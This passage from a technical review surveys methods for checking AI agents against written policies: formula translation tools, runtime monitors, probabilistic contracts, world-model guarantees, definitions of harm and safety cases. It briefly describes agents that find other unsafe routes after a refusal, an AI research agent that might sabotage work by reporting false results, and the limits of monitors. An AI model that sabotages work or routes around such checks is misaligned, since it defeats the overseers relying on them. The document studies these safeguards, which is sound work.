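ContrAgent, Soteria and VIGIL all use language models to draft formulas from written policies. ContrAgent translates each formula back into English for a person to review. Soteria's developers also went through each policy clause by clause to look for missing rules. VIGIL automatically checks that a formula refers only to actions and values that occur in the run, but this does not show that the formula means the same as the policy. One policy restricted bulk calendar changes, but the model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL raised an alarm when an agent moved a single appointment.

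Published evidence shows that errors of this kind are common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8–34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the correct meaning. A PDDL translation has to describe a planning problem, so the figure does not apply directly to a single rule about refunds, but it shows why someone should review each formula before a safety case relies on it.

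Translation can also bring back the variation that the checker was supposed to remove. VIGIL's solver always gives the same answer for the same formula, but the language model may translate the same policy differently from one run to the next. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules for each skill, which would keep the formulas the same across runs and cut most of the running time.

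### Safety and task completion

An agent that does nothing breaks no rule against harmful actions, so the survey measures how many tasks an agent completes both correctly and without violations. In one study of customer-service agents, the agents did this on fewer than 5% of tasks in most settings, even with 94% of unsafe actions blocked. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes after a refusal.

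The survey rates the certainty of seven of its nine main claims as "Very Low", the lowest rating, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of these seven claims is based on one or two studies in narrow domains, and the result on blocked actions comes from a single study.

ContrAgent's SOPBench result looks much better, but the two measures differ. SOPBench counts success on permitted tasks and safety on forbidden ones, so an agent gets full credit for stopping at a forbidden task. Soteria's results are closer to the survey's measure. Adding the monitor to its verified plans raised the share of airline tasks completed without a violation from 50% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 38% to 62% with Gemini 3 Flash. Blocking therefore does not have to reduce the number of tasks an agent completes properly. The plan probably helps, because after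 a refusal the agent can look up another permitted step instead of improvising.

Soteria still reduces the number of long tasks an agent completes. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks on Toolathlon, a benchmark with many steps per task, but it completed only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria it completed 18.6%, all without a violation. This is an improvement for someone who cannot use a result obtained by breaking the rules. Soteria also costs more to run on conversational tasks, because it makes a new plan at each turn. With the same model, an airline task cost about $0.80 instead of $0.32.

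### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Some requirements leave room for brief lapses. A support agent should keep a professional tone, but one curt reply is tolerable if the next is better. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, separates hard rules, such as a spending limit, from soft rules, such as tone. An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" a contract over sessions of T steps if two statements are true of sessions that meet the contract's starting conditions:

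- With probability at least p, the agent keeps every hard rule at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules that the agent keeps falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Both statements have counterparts in PCTL. If p is 0.95, δ is 0.1 and k is 3, the agent may break up to 10% of its soft rules at any time, and briefly more. The second statement is weaker than it sounds, because with k = 3 an agent could be rude in three of every four replies and still recover in time to satisfy it.

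The three numbers are easy to misread. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes 1 − δ as a confidence level, but the original definition uses δ as a tolerance for broken rules. The session length T must also be reported with them, because an agent with a fixed failure rate per step usually keeps all its hard rules in a smaller share of sessions when the sessions are longer.

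Bhardwaj also calculates how much recovery helps. Suppose an agent has a 0.99 probability of complying with its soft rules at each step. Its probability of complying throughout a 100-step session is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it recovers from 95% of lapses in time, the probability of an unrepaired lapse at a given step is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. By the union bound, at least 95% of sessions contain no unrepaired lapse.

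Under Bhardwaj's independence assumptions, the exact probability with recovery is 0.9995ᵀ, or 61% at 1,000 steps. This still decays exponentially, but about twenty times more slowly than without recovery. Bhardwaj describes the decay as linear, but only the bound is linear. The calculation also does not help with hard rules, because an agent cannot take back personal data it has already disclosed.

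In tests with seven language models, recovery succeeded in 17% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. If the agent in the example recovered from only 17% of lapses, the bound would fall from 95% to 17%.

Performance also varied with the tasks. Bhardwaj reports 88–100% compliance with hard rules on a purpose-built benchmark. When Soteria's developers used Agent Behavioral Contracts for comparison, 52–93% of tasks were free of violations, depending on the model and the benchmark. The two teams used different rules and measures, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they give reason not to quote Bhardwaj's range for a new application.

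### ProbGuard: a learned model of risk

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict violations. It describes each situation with a few yes-or-no predicates, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household agent is in the kitchen. It then counts how often recorded runs move from one situation to another and uses these frequencies to build a Markov chain, like the one for TaxiNet. In the paper's example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, so this move has an estimated probability of 31/184, or 16.85%.

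During a run, the model checker PRISM uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will remain safe. If the threshold is 0.9 and the result is 0.86, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt. In tests on household tasks, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without monitoring. A stricter version, which stops the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. These figures are experimental averages. A warning cannot guarantee that the agent keeps any rule, because the language model still chooses the next action.

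ProbGuard also has a formal guarantee that, with enough recorded runs, the probability it calculates differs from the true one by at most ε, at a chosen confidence level. The tests on self-driving software used 30 runs per scenario, which Wang and colleagues say is well below the number required. They wanted to see whether the warnings were useful with so little data. ProbGuard warned of every violation in the seven scenarios, but at the loosest threshold the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds in advance.

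The chain depends on the choice of predicates, however much data is used to build it. If the danger grows the longer the stove is unattended, and no predicate records how long that has been, the chain treats one minute and nine minutes alike. The chain also describes only the agent that produced the recordings, which used GPT-4o-mini in the household tests. An agent using a different language model might leave the kitchen more often, and the chain would not reflect this because ProbGuard does not update it during use.

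### The argument for three layers

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three rooms before 15:00. A first layer can check that the robot's plan respects rest periods before it sets out. A second layer can detect that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure only once it has information about the building. A third can stop the robot for a resident in the corridor only while the robot is moving. Each layer has its own contract, and its guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

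One could object that a single program might carry out all three checks at the right moments. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a program would still contain the three stages. This reply makes their claim hard to refute and reduces it mainly to an argument for certifying the stages separately. That argument is more convincing for robots than for agents that only change database records, which have little need for a layer that controls movement.

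The three layers have probabilistic guarantees, and a run is safe if no layer fails. If each layer fails in 10% of runs, the union bound guarantees that at least 70% of runs are safe. If all three always fail in the same runs, 90% are safe. A second published bound is meant to improve on the 70% by adding the probability that each pair of layers fails together. As printed, it is wrong, because when all three always fail together it gives 70% + 3 × 10% = 100%, although 10% of runs are unsafe. Subtracting the probability that all three fail together would correct it.

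When several layers use the same language model, one systematic fault in the model may make them all fail together. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different language models in different layers, but they expect some joint failures to remain because such models share much of their training data and every layer handles the same plan. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) addresses a similar concern in systems of several agents, each with its own contract. It measures how the agents' failures are related instead of assuming they are independent.

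### New models and new tasks

Bensalem and colleagues state that their contracts remain usable when a supplier replaces the language model, but that engineers must re-estimate every probability from new runs. The p of an Agent Behavioral Contract and ProbGuard's chain must also be re-estimated when the model changes.

These new estimates can be expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes rerunning a set of scenarios after every change to the prompt, tools or model, then giving a verdict of "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". Detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. For 50 scenarios and a complex agent at $5–15 per run, a single check would cost $25,000–75,000. In the paper's experiments, stopping as soon as the evidence was sufficient reduced the number of runs by 78%.

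In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) argues that most changes in an agent's behaviour come from outside the team responsible for it, for example when a supplier retires a model. Song therefore keeps the contract separate from the prompt and the model, and tests each new version several times on every scenario. An average could hide a new failure, since overall accuracy might rise from 86% to 91% while compliance with a privacy rule gets worse. For safety rules, Song requires the agent to pass every trial. The number of trials matters because ten passes out of ten rule out only failure rates above 26%, at 95% confidence.

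A deterministic rule on tool calls remains valid without a new estimate when the agent's language model is replaced, but its practical effect can change. When Xiao and colleagues gave the SOPBench agent a weaker model, ContrAgent still stopped 98% of forbidden tasks, while rules in the prompt stopped 45%, down from 94%. With ContrAgent, the agent completed 68% of permitted tasks, down from 90%.

On traces recorded from 23 models, the same rules caught between 54.7% and 100% of the unsafe ones, depending on the model. The lowest figure was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model that produced the 98% result in the live test. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements that their rules do not cover. The rules always give the same verdict on a given trace, but the share of unsafe traces they cover depends on how the agent tends to behave.

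In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a program called the Airlock receives the calls an agent requests, together with proposed proofs. The paper proves that every resulting run keeps its contract from start to close, whatever sequence of calls the agent requests. The theorem depends on assumptions about the mathematical models of the tools, so a supplier can replace the language model without affecting the theorem, but a change to a tool, such as the one that issues refunds, may invalidate it.

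## Specifying acceptable effects on the world

A rule about tool calls can cap a refund, but it does not cover what happens after the call. If an agent emails a supplier and the supplier then closes a factory, the list of calls contains only the email. Specifying acceptable effects therefore requires a description of how the world responds to the system's actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes using such descriptions for AI systems in general, including future ones more capable than people.

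### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the environment responds to the system. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable in the model's terms. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The definition also requires the specification to express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. It requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

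An appendix puts this in symbols:

- The policy π chooses the system's next action from its past observations and actions.
- The world model m takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
- The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident.
- The verifier V calculates or estimates that value, and may return a range.

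The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies within a permitted set. Suppose the probability of an accident must be at most 0.001. A system qualifies if V returns "between 0 and 0.0004", but not if V returns "between 0 and 0.02", even if the true probability is 0.0001.

The model returns a set of distributions because the modeller may not know how likely some events are. For example, a driver ahead might brake or swerve, and the verifier has to check the specification for both cases. The crosswind model likewise limited changes in the wind but didn't assign them probabilities.

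The strongest guarantee in the proposal is a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. A weaker one is a proved upper bound on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate of an upper bound on harm that approaches a correct value with more computing time but may still be too low whenever the computation is stopped. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and want at least level 8 for strong guarantees, but they place methods that are correct only in the limit at levels 6 and 7. Their definition therefore includes guarantees that they consider too weak for the most dangerous systems.

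### Screening orders for DNA

One of the paper's eight examples is a service that makes DNA to order. It must refuse sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens or toxic substances, and accept sequences that benefit health. An AI "bioengineering agent" verifies that the risk of harmful use stays below a bound for each sequence. The world model is the relationship between molecular structure and disease. At its simplest, the safety half of the specification would be

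∀ s: accept(s) ⇒ P(harm | the service makes s) ≤ ε

Before a verifier could use this line, someone would have to settle what each part means.

- The sequence s: a customer might split a dangerous sequence over several orders, so checking each order by itself may not be enough.
- Harm: which illnesses count, in how many people and over how many years?
- The probability P: biology determines what a sequence can do, but the risk also depends on the customer. A vaccine laboratory and a terrorist may order the same virus.
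- The limit ε: this is a decision about acceptable risk, which no experiment can settle.

A service that refuses every order satisfies the formula, so the half about useful sequences needs a formula of its own.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author, describes a much smaller guarantee in the comments under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A biosafety board draws up a list L of permitted sequences, and the machine must make only those:

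∀ s: make(s) ⇒ s ∈ L

Every term in this specification is exact, and the world model has to cover only the machine and the ways someone might tamper with it. The board makes the biological judgements, which the safety case includes as assumptions. Omohundro denies having proposed an automatic system that determines which sequences are safe for humans. His denial is consistent with the list, but the bioengineering agent in the 2024 paper is hard to read as anything other than such a system.

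### "Never harm a person"

This requirement is that no action in any run harms any person. The quantifiers are easy to formalise, but "harm" is difficult because it involves both causing an outcome and someone being worse off. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise and that people disagree about borderline cases. They cite several theoretical proposals.

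The simplest proposal is that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, reject this. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, so the simple definition finds no harm. Beckers and colleagues instead use three conditions:

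- H1: the person's outcome is worse than a default, the outcome that people in that situation can expect.
- H2: the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
- H3: the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

An action that meets H1 and H2 is harmful, and one that also meets H3 is "strictly" harmful. To test H2, the modeller imagines the alternative while holding some other facts as they were. The rebels did not kill the refugees, because the drone killed them first. If the modeller removes the bomb but keeps the fact that the rebels did not kill the refugees, the refugees live, so the drone harmed them.

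Suppose a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. Its makers allow drivers 10 seconds to take over, so there is too little time to hand over control, and the car steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. No injury scores 1, Bob's actual injury scores 0.5, and the worse injury from hitting the vehicle scores 0. If the default is 1, H1 is true. H2 is also true, because Bob would be unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence and we hold fixed that it did not hit the vehicle. H3 is false, because without steering into the fence the car would in fact have hit the vehicle. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him.

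Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the vehicle. If the modeller adds this third option, and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The verdict therefore depends on which alternatives the modeller lists, and also on the default. Not tipping a waiter is harmful in the United States, where a tip is the default, but not in much of Europe. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, and it does help people locate a disagreement. But to write a specification, somebody must choose the defaults and alternatives for every situation the system may meet.

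*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm relative to a default action instead of a default outcome. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them cannot harm a patient, even one who has a rare and severe allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues count the reaction as harm. Still, Richens, Beard and Thompson show that, in simple cases, their definition gives nearly the same result as Beckers and colleagues' strict harm if one tries every possible default action and adds a cut-off at the default outcome.

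Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, a medical system may be unable to avoid harm. Prescribing a drug risks an allergic reaction, but withholding it can also be harmful, because an omission can be a cause and the untreated patient may fall below the definition's default utility. A usable specification would therefore have to limit how often or how badly the system harms people. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three authors, extends the definition to amounts of harm.

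*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a harm rate, the share of people for whom the chosen action turns out worse than a given alternative would have. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so trials usually give only a range for this rate. Comparing actions by their harm rates can also produce a circular ranking, as Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show in *Counterfactual Harm* with an invented example about tuberculosis.

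| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die | 5/6 keep a latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis | 1/2 recover, with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | 1/6 recover, without side effects |

Extensive resistance is worse than resistance to weak antibiotics, which is worse than a latent infection. Under this ranking, strong antibiotics harm at most half of patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics harm at most half compared with strong ones, but weak antibiotics harm at least two thirds compared with no treatment. A hospital that accepts any change that helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though its rule forbids switching directly from no treatment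 to weak antibiotics.

A manufacturer that compares each retrained model only with the previous version could make the same mistake. Comparing every version with one fixed baseline prevents circular rankings. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average outcomes, which always gives a consistent ranking, but small benefits to many people can mask severe harm to a few in an average.

Frontier developers have not settled the definition of severe harm either. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that the reviewed safety case gives examples of severe harm, such as cyberoffence, but no formal definition. In a related paper, Google DeepMind researchers classify the permanent destruction of humanity as severe harm and a self-driving car crash as not severe, but leave the threshold between them to society.

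### Guarantees about a model

Even with an agreed definition of harm, the guarantee would apply only to the world model. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argues that such models will be "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain". Dickson's example is NASA's Perseverance lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain faults but no guarantee that the craft would land. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have developers spend that time analysing specific threats.

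Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 is correct whether the true value is 20 or 49. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation because it includes everything that can happen and some things that cannot. Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a simple backup controller if they diverge.

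Dalrymple and colleagues also account for the possibility that the model is wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε per step, a proof covering n steps supports a success probability of about (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 10,000 steps and an ε of one in 100,000, that is about 90%.

Ammann's reply works where engineers can establish the bounds separately, as they could for the crosswind car's position sensor. Elsewhere, Hatfield-Dodds's point still holds, because ε is a claim about the real world that no proof can establish. Ammann's example of a good simplified model, the simulator in which Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot, has no certified limit on its error.

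Hatfield-Dodds later answered that useful over-approximations are not feasible, and that run-time monitoring would be pointless if a guarantee really existed. The second claim is mistaken, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks part of the condition. But it is a fair complaint about the name "guaranteed safe", which omits the condition.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but a probability calculated from them may still be unreliable.

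### Effects that nobody listed

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objects that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect account of what one does not know. A commenter on Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* gives the example of a program that a programmer can prove never writes outside its own memory, but that could still send a series of normal requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every way anything on the internet can break.

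Ammann's answer is that engineers can forbid particular regions of the state space without defining safety as a whole. In one design, the advanced controller only has to keep the system where a simple backup controller can still recover it, and a verifier checks this a couple of steps ahead. The control envelope for a car works on the same principle by preserving enough distance to brake. This is convincing for cars and power grids, provided a safe fallback exists. It doesn't help with the database server, since no backup controller can undo a request that has already crashed it.

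Omohundro would instead prove that the server withstands attack. This replaces an impossible list of everything the program must not do with a finite statement of what the server must withstand. But this approach protects only systems that someone has rebuilt and verified, and Omohundro expects the period before that work is finished to be the most dangerous.

People are harder to protect in this way. Ammann wants the approach to handle AI systems that could manipulate human psychology, and another commenter asked how anyone could write a sound over-approximation of such manipulation. Ammann's method doesn't need one because it restricts what the AI can communicate. If the AI must prove that its solution is correct and unique, it can only give that solution or decline. This choice conveys at most one bit, which is too little for a hidden message.

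Few tasks have a single correct answer, however. Ammann concedes to critics that the approach does not suit chatbots, because formally specifying safety for open-ended language seems intractable.

### Biology and neural networks

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the systems involved are too complex. Formal tools cannot handle the weights of even a small language model, and a proof that a DNA sequence is safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

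Omohundro has a good answer to the objection about weights. He agrees that verifying large networks is probably impractical, and proposes a "gatekeeper" that checks only what the network produces. The network must supply a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper blocks the action if the proof fails. Soteria checks agents' plans in the same way, except that the verifier constructs the proof.

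Ammann argues that infection could be ruled out without simulating a whole body, by showing that none of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. This requires modelling a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only viruses, while the original specification also includes toxic substances. Ammann concedes that the wider scheme built on the test is beyond current capabilities. Omohundro's list of permitted sequences is much easier to verify because it leaves the biological question to people.

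Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This does not follow, because such a system needs to predict only one course of action that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every course of action. People also need not be able to inspect the system's model.

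### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Since 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work towards such demonstrations through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

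ARIA had been about to select a team to develop specialised AI for the programme's tools, but it cancelled the selection and moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools themselves. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). General-purpose models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, so many of the abilities the team would have worked on were likely to arrive anyway. The programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, gives a second reason, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

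Ammann, who now directs the programme, describes a common language in which engineers could combine differential equations, Markov chains, conventional software and neural networks in one model. They would write specifications as probabilistic temporal formulas and as questions about what would have happened under different conditions. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model, the theory behind SQL databases. So far the language is a goal, and the thesis promises a reference definition with formal semantics but mentions no finished version. The programme ends in late 2027.

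One specification in the thesis is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. This fixed baseline avoids the circularity in the tuberculosis example, but it can be too lenient. In Bob's case, doing nothing means hitting the stationary vehicle, so the car meets the specification by steering into the fence, even if an alert would have spared him any injury.

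The first applications are in cybersecurity, where specifications can avoid the word "harm". Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is a precedent. Its verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a manned helicopter. Applications in energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature.

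Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs more than with models and specifications. The thesis partly supports this prediction. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. The programme is therefore also funding tools that show auditors hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples.

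### A safety case that allows some errors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) outlines a different kind of guarantee for systems that work mainly in language. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for example by reporting false results. During training, AI systems argue against each other about an answer, and a judge decides which one wins. The researchers hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

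The safety argument based on debate rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays about as honest in deployment, and its deployment context can tolerate some errors. The guarantee is about the agent's answers, and errors are acceptable if they are rare and the context can tolerate them. Dalrymple and colleagues instead want a bound on harmful effects, calculated from a world model.

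Suppose the agent answers 10,000 questions and gets 0.1% of them wrong. The company can tolerate these ten errors if each wastes a week of a researcher's time, but not if any one of them could lead to the release of a dangerous model. A dishonest agent could choose which ten questions to get wrong, so the company has to show that it can tolerate errors on the worst ten, not just on a random ten. This approach avoids a formal world model, but somebody still has to work out what a wrong answer can lead to.

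### Starting from hazards

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most safety cases for frontier AI use the method's name but omit much of its practice. Developers typically test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because the tests found no dangerous capability or behaviour. An aerospace engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the safety argument.

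The researchers justify these cases by the method's record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is weak support if the techniques behind it are missing. They want developers to begin with a risk assessment, in which they identify the hazards, assess and control the risks, decide what level is acceptable, and keep monitoring until the system is retired. For a model that might help someone make biological weapons, this could mean changing the training data or methods early on, as well as testing the trained model.

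They also find faults in the arguments themselves. In one published example, no reasoning connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. They object to a proposal for separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

Feakins and colleagues think the existing tests could form an important part of a fuller case. Their criticism applies more to a case built only on tests than to the debate sketch, because two of the sketch's four claims are about what training achieves and a third is about behaviour in use.

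A hazard-first approach would also help with specification, because it ties each requirement to an accident it should prevent. The AMLAS engineers could derive a detection rate at 80 metres from the hazard "the car drives through a junction" because they knew the car's top speed and how hard it could brake. There is not yet a comparable way to calculate a numerical limit on a model's answers from the hazard "the model helps someone make a weapon". For frontier models, a hazard analysis can therefore identify missing guarantees more easily than it can supply numbers for them.
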